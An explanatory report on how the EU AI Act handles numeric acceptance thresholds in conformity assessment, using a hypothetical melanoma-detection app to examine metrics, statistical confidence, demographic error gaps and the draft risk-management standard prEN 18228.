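# Who should set numeric acceptance thresholds in AI conformity assessment

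## What conformity assessment requires and where the AI Act gives no number

Software that examines a photograph of a mole and reports whether it might be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, can be wrong in two ways. It can flag a harmless mole, and the patient then has a worrying and unnecessary examination. Or it can pass over a melanoma, and the patient may go without treatment. No such system finds every case, so before one goes on sale in the European Union somebody has to decide how many cancers it may miss. If the system must find 95 of every 100 melanomas, up to 50 of every 1,000 people with the disease may get a false all-clear. If it need only find 90, up to 100 may. (Both figures are only illustrations.)

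An acceptance threshold, or pass mark, is the value that a measured result must reach for a system to pass. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, the company behind the system must test it against such thresholds, but the Act does not set their values.

An advertised accuracy figure does not settle whether a system is accurate enough either. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses a skin cancer app whose makers claimed 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is rare, a program could match that figure without detecting a single case. If 2 people in 1,000 have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is right 998 times, or 99.8% of the time.

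### How EU product law divides the work

The AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems much as EU law regulates lifts and toys, under a model known as the New Legislative Framework. Legislators write only essential requirements, which state the results a product must achieve or the risks it must avoid, and standards supply the technical detail. Conformity assessment is the procedure by which the maker shows, before sale, that the product meets the requirements. For AI systems this duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and puts the CE mark on the system. An organisation that uses the system, such as a clinic, is a deployer and has to follow the provider's instructions.

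The relevant standards are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draft at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The drafting committee for the AI Act is JTC 21, which two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a provider who does so gains the presumption of conformity. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. In its guidance on AI standards, the Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, who then have to show that the system does not conform. The Commission reviews the content of each standard against the Act before citing it.

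This model depends on the essential requirements being usable by themselves. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the requirements should be worded precisely enough for providers and authorities to judge compliance even where no standard exists. This has worked in many older product sectors, but it is harder to see how it works for a requirement that a system be accurate to an "appropriate" level, when the people applying it may disagree about which errors matter and how much.

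### Which systems an outsider checks

An AI system is high-risk under the Act in two cases. The first is when its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and elections. The second is when the system is a product covered by the existing safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an independent check of the product before sale. The skin cancer system would most likely qualify under the second case, as a medical device.

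For most of Annex III there is no independent check. The provider uses internal control, which means that it verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process matches what it has written down. This is the route for every area on the list except biometrics. Exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring, all of them examples of high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, can therefore reach the market on the provider's own judgement that they are accurate enough. (The Commission has the power to bring these areas under outside assessment later, if internal control turns out to protect people poorly and enough assessors are available.)

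For biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, the assessment route depends on whether the provider has applied harmonised standards. A provider that has applied them in full may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. A provider that has applied them only in part or not at all must use a notified body, as must every provider while neither the standards nor a substitute from the Commission exists. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

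Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it can obtain the training and test data where it needs them. It can require further tests, and it must carry out tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. It then issues a certificate or refuses one, with detailed reasons.

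Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, go through the procedure set by their own sector's law, and that assessment includes the AI Act's requirements. Notified bodies have the same powers in these assessments to see data, demand tests and inspect the model. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, added an assessment of the provider's quality management system to these sector procedures. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. The regulation kept the rule that a manufacturer of a high-risk AI product may do this only if it has also applied standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems.

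Cars, trains and aircraft are in Section B, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to them directly, and each sector's own legislation has to incorporate those requirements. Legislators added machinery to Section B in 2026 because they saw a risk of overlap between the machinery rules and the AI Act, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

The rules for medical devices may also change. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a Commission proposal of December 2025 that would make device law the primary framework for medical AI. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD expects the AI Act's requirements for these products to end up in an annex of the device regulations. The Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, and a plenary vote was due in December 2026,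 according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, objected in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act altogether. Until the reform becomes law, the skin cancer system remains subject to the provisions below.

### Where the text calls for a threshold

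The parts of the Act that bear directly on the pass mark are Article 9, Article 15 and Annex IV. Their wording here comes from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up version of the amended text.

Article 9 requires a provider to manage risk, which the Act defines as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The provider has to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, remove or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and add controls for those it cannot remove. Some risk will usually remain. Paragraph 5 requires that this residual risk, both for each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable", but that sentence does not specify who judges or by what criterion. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management system.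 The Commission has asked for a standard on risk management, among other subjects.

Paragraph 8 of the same article comes closest to requiring a number. Providers must test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". A metric is the quantity that a test measures, such as the share of melanomas that the system detects. The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", but the term most naturally means a minimum or maximum for a rate, such as at least 95% of melanomas detected, possibly with a stated degree of statistical confidence. Because the thresholds must be "prior defined", a provider cannot run the test first and then set the pass mark just below the result. But nothing in the paragraph expressly forbids a provider who fails from lowering the mark and testing again.

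The Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A detection rate that is acceptable in a tool for dermatologists, who will examine the mole anyway, may be too low for an app that people use at home instead of seeing a doctor. The provider decides which of these it is selling, so it has some control over the standard by which a threshold is judged, as well as over the threshold itself.

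Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the Commission, in its request to the standards bodies, explained accuracy broadly as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, as distinct from the statistic of the same name. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", which concern how to measure a level. Even a perfect benchmark could show only that the skin cancer system finds 91% of melanomas, not whether 91% is enough.

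Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. This helps a clinic choose between two products, but paragraph 3 sets no minimum accuracy. A provider who declares a poor detection rate has complied with it, even if an authority later concludes that the system fails paragraph 1.

Under Annex IV, the provider's technical documentation must include its metrics, its test reports, the overall expected level of accuracy and the accuracy for the particular groups of people on whom it intends the system to be used. It must also include "a description of the appropriateness of the performance metrics". Annex IV does not explicitly require the provider to justify the threshold. An assessor can probably still find the reasoning in the detailed description of the risk management system, which the annex also requires and which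 covers the Article 9 thresholds. But a provider could explain at length why it measured the detection rate without saying much about why it accepted 90%.

Article 8 gives some guidance by tying all these requirements to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If most competing products find 95% of melanomas, a provider would have some trouble defending a system that finds 80%. This sets a relative minimum where comparable products exist and publish comparable results. It helps little with the first product of its kind, and it doesn't help determine whether the whole field is good enough.

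### What Articles 40, 41 and 43 allow others to do

Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards that cover all the requirements for high-risk systems, and gives systems that meet those standards a presumption of conformity. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission must also request standards that help providers comply with the AI Act and their sector's product law together. The article neither requires standards bodies to set numeric thresholds nor prohibits them from doing so.

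The presumption of conformity holds only "to the extent that" a standard covers a requirement. Suppose a cited standard explains how to choose, test and document a pass mark but sets no number, and a provider follows it and arrives at 85%. The standard could be read as covering the accuracy requirement, so that authorities must presume 85% to be appropriate, or as covering only the method, so that the level remains open to challenge. Article 40 does not resolve this. Much will depend on the annex to each cited standard, which matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements.

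Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications when standards fail. These are the Commission's own technical requirements, and they carry the same presumption of conformity. The Commission may adopt them only if the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights. There must also be no reference to suitable standards in the Official Journal, and none expected within a reasonable period. A provider may depart from common specifications if it can justify its solution as at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the corresponding specifications.

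Article 43 sets the assessment routes and so determines who can accept or reject a provider's pass mark before sale. A notified body that considers 85% too low can refuse the certificate. Because it has no official figure to compare with the provider's, it must either decide for itself what is appropriate or check only that the provider's reasoning is complete. Two notified bodies could reach different answers on the same system, and the AI Act lets the provider choose which one to approach. Under internal control, the first outside body to assess the pass mark is a market surveillance authority, after the product is already in use.

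### When the requirements begin to apply

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has postponed the provisions that call for a threshold. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For the uses in Annex III, Articles 9 and 15 and the other requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in the products of Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council of the EU gave the delay in standards as one reason for changing the Act. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had been published, according to European Parliament Research's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

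Articles 40, 41 and 43 are not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2026, so the bodies that might set numeric thresholds can act before any provider has to meet one. The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the law for Section A products already protects people at least as well as the AI Act. Particular requirements of the Act, possibly including those on risk and accuracy, can then apply to those products in a more limited form.

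### Four candidates for setting the number

The provider could set the threshold, since it knows the system and its purpose best and Article 9 already expects it to test against thresholds defined in advance. Standards bodies could set it in harmonised standards, so that every provider who wants the presumption of conformity uses the same figure. Legislators and regulators could set it in law or in common specifications, on the ground that people who answer to the public should decide how much harm is tolerable. Or the sectors that use the systems could set it from their own norms. The medical profession, for example, would decide how many melanomas a system may miss.

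## What goes into a single acceptance threshold

Suppose that the skin cancer system must detect at least 90% of melanomas to pass. This looks like a complete rule, but two laboratories could apply it to the same software and reach opposite verdicts without either of them making a mistake. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any such verdict: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, how and on whom to measure them, and where to put the acceptance threshold. "At least 90%" settles the fourth choice, and "of melanomas" settles part of the first. The rest is still open. (The figures for the skin cancer system below are illustrations, not measurements of a real product.)

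### The decision threshold inside the system

Software that classifies images usually computes a score for each image and reports a label such as "melanoma" when the score exceeds a cut-off, called the decision threshold. The decision threshold applies to one image at a time, whereas the acceptance threshold applies to the result of a whole test.

Moving the decision threshold trades missed cancers against false alarms. Take 10,000 people, of whom 100 have melanoma. With a low decision threshold, the software finds 94 of the 100, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, is 94% (computer scientists call this recall). It correctly clears 80% of the 9,900 people without melanoma, which is its specificity, and gives the other 1,980 a false alarm. With a higher decision threshold, it might find only 90 melanomas but clear 95% of the people without one.

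| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed melanomas | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low decision threshold | 94% | 80% | 6 | 1,980 |
| Higher decision threshold | 90% | 95% | 10 | 495 |
| Flag every photograph | 100% | 0% | 0 | 9,900 |

All three rows meet the 90% mark, including the useless program in the last one. A minimum sensitivity alone therefore constrains a provider very little. The provider can lower the decision threshold until the software passes and leave clinics to deal with the false alarms.

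In face recognition, the organisation that uses the software often makes the final choice of decision threshold. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described the threshold as something the system's owner sets to implement a policy. The policy may be a security objective or a limit on how many possible matches go to human reviewers, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), and owners often rely on the supplier's recommendation. If a deployer changes the threshold after the conformity assessment, the error rates that the assessor accepted no longer describe the system in use. So a pass mark needs to come with a decision threshold, or at least a permitted range for it.

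### Which errors the metric counts

Plain accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed melanoma. In this population, it would therefore rank the program that always answers "no melanoma" (99%) above the software with the low decision threshold (about 80%).

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to multiply one kind of error by a factor that expresses its relative importance. In the table, moving from the higher decision threshold to the lower one catches 4 more melanomas and causes 1,485 more false alarms, or about 371 for each additional melanoma caught. Someone who considers a missed melanoma 100 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the higher threshold, and someone who considers it 1,000 times as bad should prefer the lower one. Testing can measure the ratio of false alarms to melanomas caught, but it can't determine how much worse a missed melanoma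 is. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that even assuming such a factor exists is a value judgement, since it implies that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

Different uses may call for different metrics. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares a filter that selects harmless videos for children with a system that looks for shoplifters. The filter needs high precision, the share of selected videos that are in fact harmless, because leaving out some acceptable videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shop may prefer high recall, the share of shoplifters the system detects, and accept some false alerts.

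Even for a single piece of software, the appropriate metric can depend on the mode of operation. At an aircraft boarding gate, a face recognition system returns a match only if the score exceeds the decision threshold, so a maximum rate of false matches makes sense. Police investigators have often used a mode with no decision threshold, in which the system always returns a fixed number of the most similar faces. As NIST explains, every search for a person who is not in the database then produces false candidates, so the false positive rate is 100% by design. Human examiners have to reject these candidates, so testing the software alone gives little indication of how often the police will pursue the wrong person.

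### How to balance several metrics

A provider that measures both sensitivity and specificity can combine them into one number or set a pass mark for each. A common combination is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two. The software with the low decision threshold scores 87% on it. A system with 75% sensitivity and 99% specificity gets the same score but misses 25 of the 100 melanomas instead of 6. Both would meet a pass mark of 85% for balanced accuracy.

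The F-score combines precision and recall, and has a parameter, β, for giving recall more weight. The weight is not easy to read from β because the formula squares it. A missed case counts as much as a false alarm when β is 1, but four times as much when β is 2. An assessor who sees only the final score would have trouble working out what the provider had prioritised.

Another popular combination is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC summarises performance over all decision thresholds, so it is the same for every setting of one program. It can help a buyer choose between programs, but it can't show whether the setting in use is safe.

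Separate pass marks, such as at least 90% sensitivity and at least 75% specificity, make the priorities visible but don't remove the need for them, since a stricter mark for one metric still favours it over the other. The AI Act requires separate accuracy figures for particular groups. It does not explicitly extend this requirement to separate metrics, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest the same reasoning may apply.

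### What happens when the disease is rarer

Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the disease. In the example it is 1%, and only 94 of the 2,074 people the software flags at the low decision threshold have melanoma, a precision of 4.5%. Suppose a specialist clinic uses the software at the same threshold, and 20% of its patients have melanoma. Among 10,000 patients, the software misses 120 of the 2,000 melanomas and raises 1,600 false alarms. Precision rises to 54% because there are many more people with melanoma to detect and fewer people without it to flag by mistake.

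The sensitivity and specificity are identical in both places, so pass marks for those two metrics would give the same verdict. A pass mark of 50% for precision would accept the software in the clinic and reject it for screening the general public. Anyone who writes a pass mark for precision has to state the prevalence at which it applies. (In reality sensitivity and specificity would probably change too, because a specialist's patients have different moles from everyone else's.)

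Face searches have a similar problem, which NIST illustrates with a casino that wants to recognise 500 known cheats. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and compares each visitor with all 500 cheats, about 1 visitor in 2,000 triggers a false alarm. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino has 5 false alarms to investigate. If it extended the list to 5,000 people, it would have about 50. Many search algorithms behave roughly like this, although NIST has found some whose false alarm rate stays fairly constant as the list grows. For the others, a deployer can learn little from a pass mark of one in a million until it knows the size of its own list.

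### How sure the result has to be

A test on 100 melanomas is only a sample, so its result depends partly on chance. If the software finds 94 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity runs from about 87% to 98%. If the test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. The software passes if the rule compares its measured sensitivity with the 90% threshold, but fails if the rule requires the lower end of the interval to exceed 90%. If it finds 940 of 1,000 melanomas, its measured sensitivity is still 94%, but the interval narrows to about 92% to 95% and the software passes under both rules.

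The choice of rule determines who bears the risk of a misleading test. If only the measured value counts, patients bear it, because software with a true sensitivity of 87% has a 23% chance of finding at least 90 of 100 melanomas and passing. That chance rises to 55% if the provider can run three such tests on different patients and submit the best result. If the lower end of the interval counts, the risk falls on the provider and on any patients who would have benefited from the system. The software then has to find at least 96 of the 100, and a good system with a true sensitivity of 94% would fail about 72% of the time.

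Larger tests reduce both problems, but they are expensive. At a prevalence of 1%, a provider would need to screen about 100,000 people to find 1,000 melanomas. It could instead collect photographs from hospital archives, but these may contain too many obvious or advanced cases.

Very low failure rates require far larger tests. Suppose that a pass mark allows fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 uses, and that a system completes *n* independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate were *p*, the probability of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%:

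(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the provider needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the provider needs about 47,000 trials.

The trials also have to be independent of each other and resemble real use. Thirty thousand photographs of 3,000 patients are weaker evidence than 30,000 photographs of different patients, because a system tends to get pictures of the same mole all right or all wrong. So a body that sets a very low failure rate as the pass mark is also deciding how large the test must be, and that test may be too expensive for anyone to run.

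### Who is in the test

Even a large test can mislead if the people in it differ from those on whom the system will be used. Developers usually guard against this with stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of, for instance, men and women the same in the training and test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this becomes difficult with several characteristics at once. Balancing sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis together requires a very large dataset, and developers without one often preserve each proportion separately but not the combinations. The test may then give a poor estimate for Black women, say, even though the dataset has the right shares of women and of Black patients. The type of camera and the difficulty of the cases can also matter.

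An overall result can hide such differences. The 94 detected melanomas might consist of 88 out of 90 in patients with light skin and 6 out of 10 in patients with dark skin. Sensitivity in the smaller group would be 60%, with a confidence interval from about 26% to 88%, so there may be a serious problem, but the test would not show how serious. A requirement that every group reach 90% only works if the test includes enough cases from every group.

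Some of the most detailed measurements of group differences concern face recognition. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page reports how often algorithms wrongly match high-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's decision threshold so that its overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000. At this setting, one algorithm's false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. If the maximum acceptable rate were 1 in 10,000, the algorithm would pass for the Polish men, but its rate for the older Nigerian women would be almost 140 times the limit.

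In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. They found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by factors of less than 3. They criticised most academic studies for setting a separate decision threshold for each group to equalise false positives, then comparing only false negatives. Most real systems use one fixed threshold for everybody, so this method hides the larger difference, which is in false positives.

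Such gaps are not inevitable. Grother and colleagues found that several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, and that some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives between groups. Some providers might therefore be able to meet a strict pass mark for the worst-affected group. NIST advises system owners to set the decision threshold according to the group with the most false positives. This protects that group from false matches, but a higher decision threshold also makes the system miss more true matches in every group.

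### What happens in another hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that uses the records to warn staff which patients may have sepsis. Several research groups have tested the first version on their own hospital data. Their results ranged from an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to a strong 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model would have met a pass mark of 0.75 in some of these evaluations and fallen far short in others.

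Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version learns from data at the hospital that will use it, whereas the first used the same fixed coefficients everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. This is a clear improvement on the earlier range, though the evaluations took place in different hospitals and are not directly comparable. Local training may be part of the reason for the improvement. The second version still had low precision and produced many alerts, and its performance varied considerably between institutions. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients.

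Local training also makes conformity assessment harder. The provider sells one product, but each hospital ends up with a somewhat different model, and a test before sale can't cover models that don't exist yet.

The sepsis evaluations also involve choices that a pass mark would need to specify. The model updates its prediction repeatedly during a stay, so a researcher can judge it once per patient, for example by the highest prediction, or judge every prediction separately. Sepsis also has more than one definition, so researchers may disagree about which patients had it. For melanoma, the corresponding decision is what counts as the correct answer, which could be a biopsy result or a dermatologist's opinion of the photograph.

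### Whether a benchmark measures the right thing

A benchmark is a test that uses the same data and metric for every system. This makes results comparable and removes some of the provider's freedom to choose convenient data. A benchmark is valid only to the extent that a good score reflects good performance in the intended use.

*Artificial Intelligence*, CEN's March 2026 draft standard for the AI Act on evaluating computer vision, describes its metrics as "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" that do not by themselves guarantee stable performance in every setting. It also rejects a single universal metric and calls for test data that are statistically representative of real operating conditions. Some of its metrics contain thresholds of their own. For example, when software locates an object in an image, the evaluator must decide how much the predicted outline has to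 overlap with the true one to count as a detection. The typical requirement is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a stricter one would lower the same software's detection rate.

Critics argue that the images in NIST's face recognition tests are too good to represent real deployments. NIST accepts that it doesn't have images with every possible defect, but replies that image quality affects the two error rates differently. False positive rates differ greatly between groups even with excellent portraits, whereas false negatives increase when image quality is poor. The tests are therefore good evidence that false positives are unevenly distributed between groups, but weaker evidence that a system will recognise people in bad light.

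Error rates also depend on the age of the reference photograph and of the person in it. In results Grother presented in June 2026, one algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males whose reference photograph dated from their early teens and was ten years old. It performed best on people who were between 30 and 60 at the time of the first photograph. A benchmark of recent adult portraits would give a school or a youth service far too favourable an impression of the algorithm's accuracy.

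Providers can test for some of these changes by altering the input, for instance by blurring the photographs. Tamponi and colleagues describe robustness as a comparison with performance under normal conditions and a limit on how far performance may fall. That limit is another pass mark. If the skin cancer system finds 94% of melanomas in clear photographs and 88% in slightly blurred ones, someone has to decide whether a six-percentage-point fall is tolerable and how much blur the test should include.

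### Where to put the mark

Once these matters are settled, 90% has a definite meaning, and the next question is whether it is high enough. The obvious comparison is with a doctor, but the answer again depends on the software's intended purpose. In an example from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, software that replaces dermatologists' yearly examinations of high-risk patients should outperform the dermatologists, while software that only assists general practitioners could be useful with a lower sensitivity.

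It is less clear which doctor should serve as the comparison, since the average dermatologist may be much less accurate than the best one. The comparison also has to cover both kinds of error. If dermatologists detect 88% of melanomas (sensitivity) and clear 90% of harmless moles (specificity), software with 94% sensitivity and 80% specificity misses fewer melanomas but flags more harmless moles. For a new procedure there is no human performance to compare with, so whoever sets the threshold has to judge directly how much harm is acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude from this variety that uniform thresholds cannot work under the AI Act.

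A pass mark that is hard to get around would need to specify much more than "90% of melanomas". It might require the software, at one stated decision threshold, to detect at least 90% of biopsy-confirmed melanomas and clear at least 75% of harmless moles, with the lower ends of both 95% confidence intervals above those figures. It would also require at least 1,000 melanomas from patients whose photographs the developer had not used in training, and enough cases to apply the same rule to each skin type. If a body sets only the 90% figure, whoever designs the test decides everything else. Under internal control that is the provider, who could meet the figure by choosing a lower decision threshold, a smaller sample or easier patients.

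## The case for letting providers set their own thresholds

The company that built the skin cancer system has studied it more closely than anyone else. It knows which phone cameras take photographs that the software misclassifies, which skin types were scarce in the training data, and whether the customers are dermatologists or worried people at home. An outside body would need most of this information to choose a sensible acceptance threshold, and would have to get it from the provider.

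### Why one number does not fit every use

An acceptance threshold usually rests on some limit on harm, and the step from the limit to the threshold depends on how people use the system. Suppose the provider decides that no more than 1 user in 2,000 may have a melanoma that the software misses and nobody else catches in time. Call this limit *r*. Let *p* be the share of users who have melanoma, and *u* the share of the software's misses that nobody else catches. The rate of harm is *p* × (1 − sensitivity) × *u*, so keeping it at or below *r* requires:

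sensitivity ≥ 1 − *r* / (*p* × *u*)

The same limit then gives very different thresholds (again, the figures are only illustrations):

| Use | Users with melanoma (*p*) | Misses nobody else catches (*u*) | Minimum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| App for the public at home | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| Tool for dermatologists, ordinary patients | 1% | 20% | 75% |
| Tool for dermatologists, specialist clinic | 20% | 20% | 98.75% |

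If a regulator fixed the threshold at 95% sensitivity for all three uses, dermatologists with ordinary patients could not use a tool with 80% sensitivity, although it would harm fewer people than a home app that just passes. In the specialist clinic, a tool with exactly 95% sensitivity would pass and leave 1 patient in 500 with an untreated melanoma, four times the limit. These differences arise among three uses of the same software. For exam scoring or credit scoring, even the metric would be different.

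The provider is in a good position to estimate *p* and *u*. It may need a study to do so, because a doctor who trusts a false all-clear might examine the mole less carefully, which would raise *u*. But the provider cannot measure *r*, or determine from its knowledge of the software how many untreated melanomas are tolerable. Its knowledge is therefore a strong reason to let it convert a limit on harm into a required test result, but a much weaker reason to let it set that limit.

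Another argument is that a threshold written into a standard can be out of date by the time the standard is published. *AI Risk Management*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, gives April 2024 as the start of work on the European risk management standard for AI, which is due for publication in March 2027. A detection rate set at the start would be almost three years old at publication. A provider can revise its own threshold as soon as better products appear, and the Act's reference to the generally acknowledged state of the art gives it a reason to do so.

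Providers' responsibility matters too. A company that meets an official 90% can stop there, even if it knows that a few months of work would bring the system to 95%. A company that has to justify its own figure can't use the official one as an excuse. (This assumes that providers don't simply choose low figures, which is an empirical question.)

### From management policy to pass mark

JTC 21's draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, takes this approach. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Each provider must instead set its own risk acceptability criteria, which are objective rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable. The limit of 1 user in 2,000 is one example.

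The process starts with the provider's management. Clause 4.2.2, under management responsibilities, covers a policy for establishing the criteria. Such a policy is more general than a threshold. For example, the skin cancer company might decide that an app for home use must leave people no worse off than a visit to a general practitioner, and that it will review this comparison every year. If the company's leaders commit to that before development ends, the engineers have less room to choose a rule that their software happens to satisfy.

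Clause 4.4.2 covers the process for establishing and updating criteria for residual risk. Like the Act, the draft defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. It adds that the probability includes people's exposure to the hazardous situation and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm, which is roughly what *p* and *u* express in the calculation above. Severity doesn't have to be a number. A provider could therefore write a criterion such as "no more than 1 in 2,000 for a delayed cancer diagnosis". It could also sort risks into categories such as "rare" and "serious" and decide which combinations to accept, though criteria of this kind are harder to turn into a pass mark, even if they are easier to write.

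A separate clause, 4.4.3, covers criteria for the overall residual risk, because acceptable risks can add up. Suppose the system has five hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously harming a user, and the provider accepts anything up to that level. Every hazard passes, but together they expose users to a risk of about 1 in 2,000. Without a criterion for the total, a provider could also make a large risk look acceptable by dividing it into several small ones.

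The provider then writes a risk management plan (clause 4.5) and a test plan (clause 8.2). The draft defines a test plan as a detailed description of the objectives of testing and the means and schedule for achieving them. For the home app, the test plan is the natural place to convert 1 in 2,000 into a sensitivity of 95% and to specify the decision threshold, which patients to include and how to treat statistical uncertainty. The test plan belongs in the risk management file, which holds the provider's records of the whole process. If the file contains dated versions of the plan, an assessor can see whether the provider lowered the pass mark after a disappointing test.

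The provider evaluates risk in several rounds. It first estimates and evaluates each risk (clauses 6.3 and 7). It then applies control measures and evaluates the remaining risk, both individually (clause 9.3) and overall (clause 10). A review follows, and clause 12 covers collecting information before and after sale. If clinics report that the software misses 8% of melanomas when the test suggested 4%, the provider has to reconsider its estimate, and perhaps the product. This ongoing feedback is one of the better reasons for letting the provider set thresholds, since complaints and incident reports tend to reach it first.

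iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, an online catalogue entry with a longer sample of the draft, includes the definition of acceptable risk as a level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Under this definition, the provider is supposed to find out what society accepts rather than follow its own preferences. The draft also describes consultation as useful for considering different views when defining the criteria. The stakeholders include public authorities and the people affected, who can be represented by organisations such as charities and advocacy groups.

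This idea is attractive but hard for a software company to apply, because there is no official record of society's current values on missed melanomas. A provider could survey patients, ask dermatologists or copy the error rates that people already tolerate from doctors, and these methods may well produce different results. The drafters evidently saw the difficulty, since Annex D of the draft covers the objective evidence behind risk acceptability criteria. But the annex is informative, which in standards means that it offers guidance without adding requirements.

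### Where the draft stands

Providers cannot yet rely on prEN 18228. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026), which covers JTC 21's work, the drafters finalised the text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. The European enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, opened on 7 May 2026. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), took comments until 9 July.

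A second round of public comment followed in Germany in the autumn. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a bilingual edition of the draft, was open for comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026, and DIN has withdrawn the English-only edition it issued in June. DIN does not describe the autumn round as a second European enquiry. The contents page of the new edition, DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), has the same main clauses as the May draft, so the round may just be a national consultation on the translated text. In early November, DIN's project page still listed the two drafts but no finished standard.

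iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. That would leave providers about eight months before the requirements for Annex III systems begin to apply, and they gain no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

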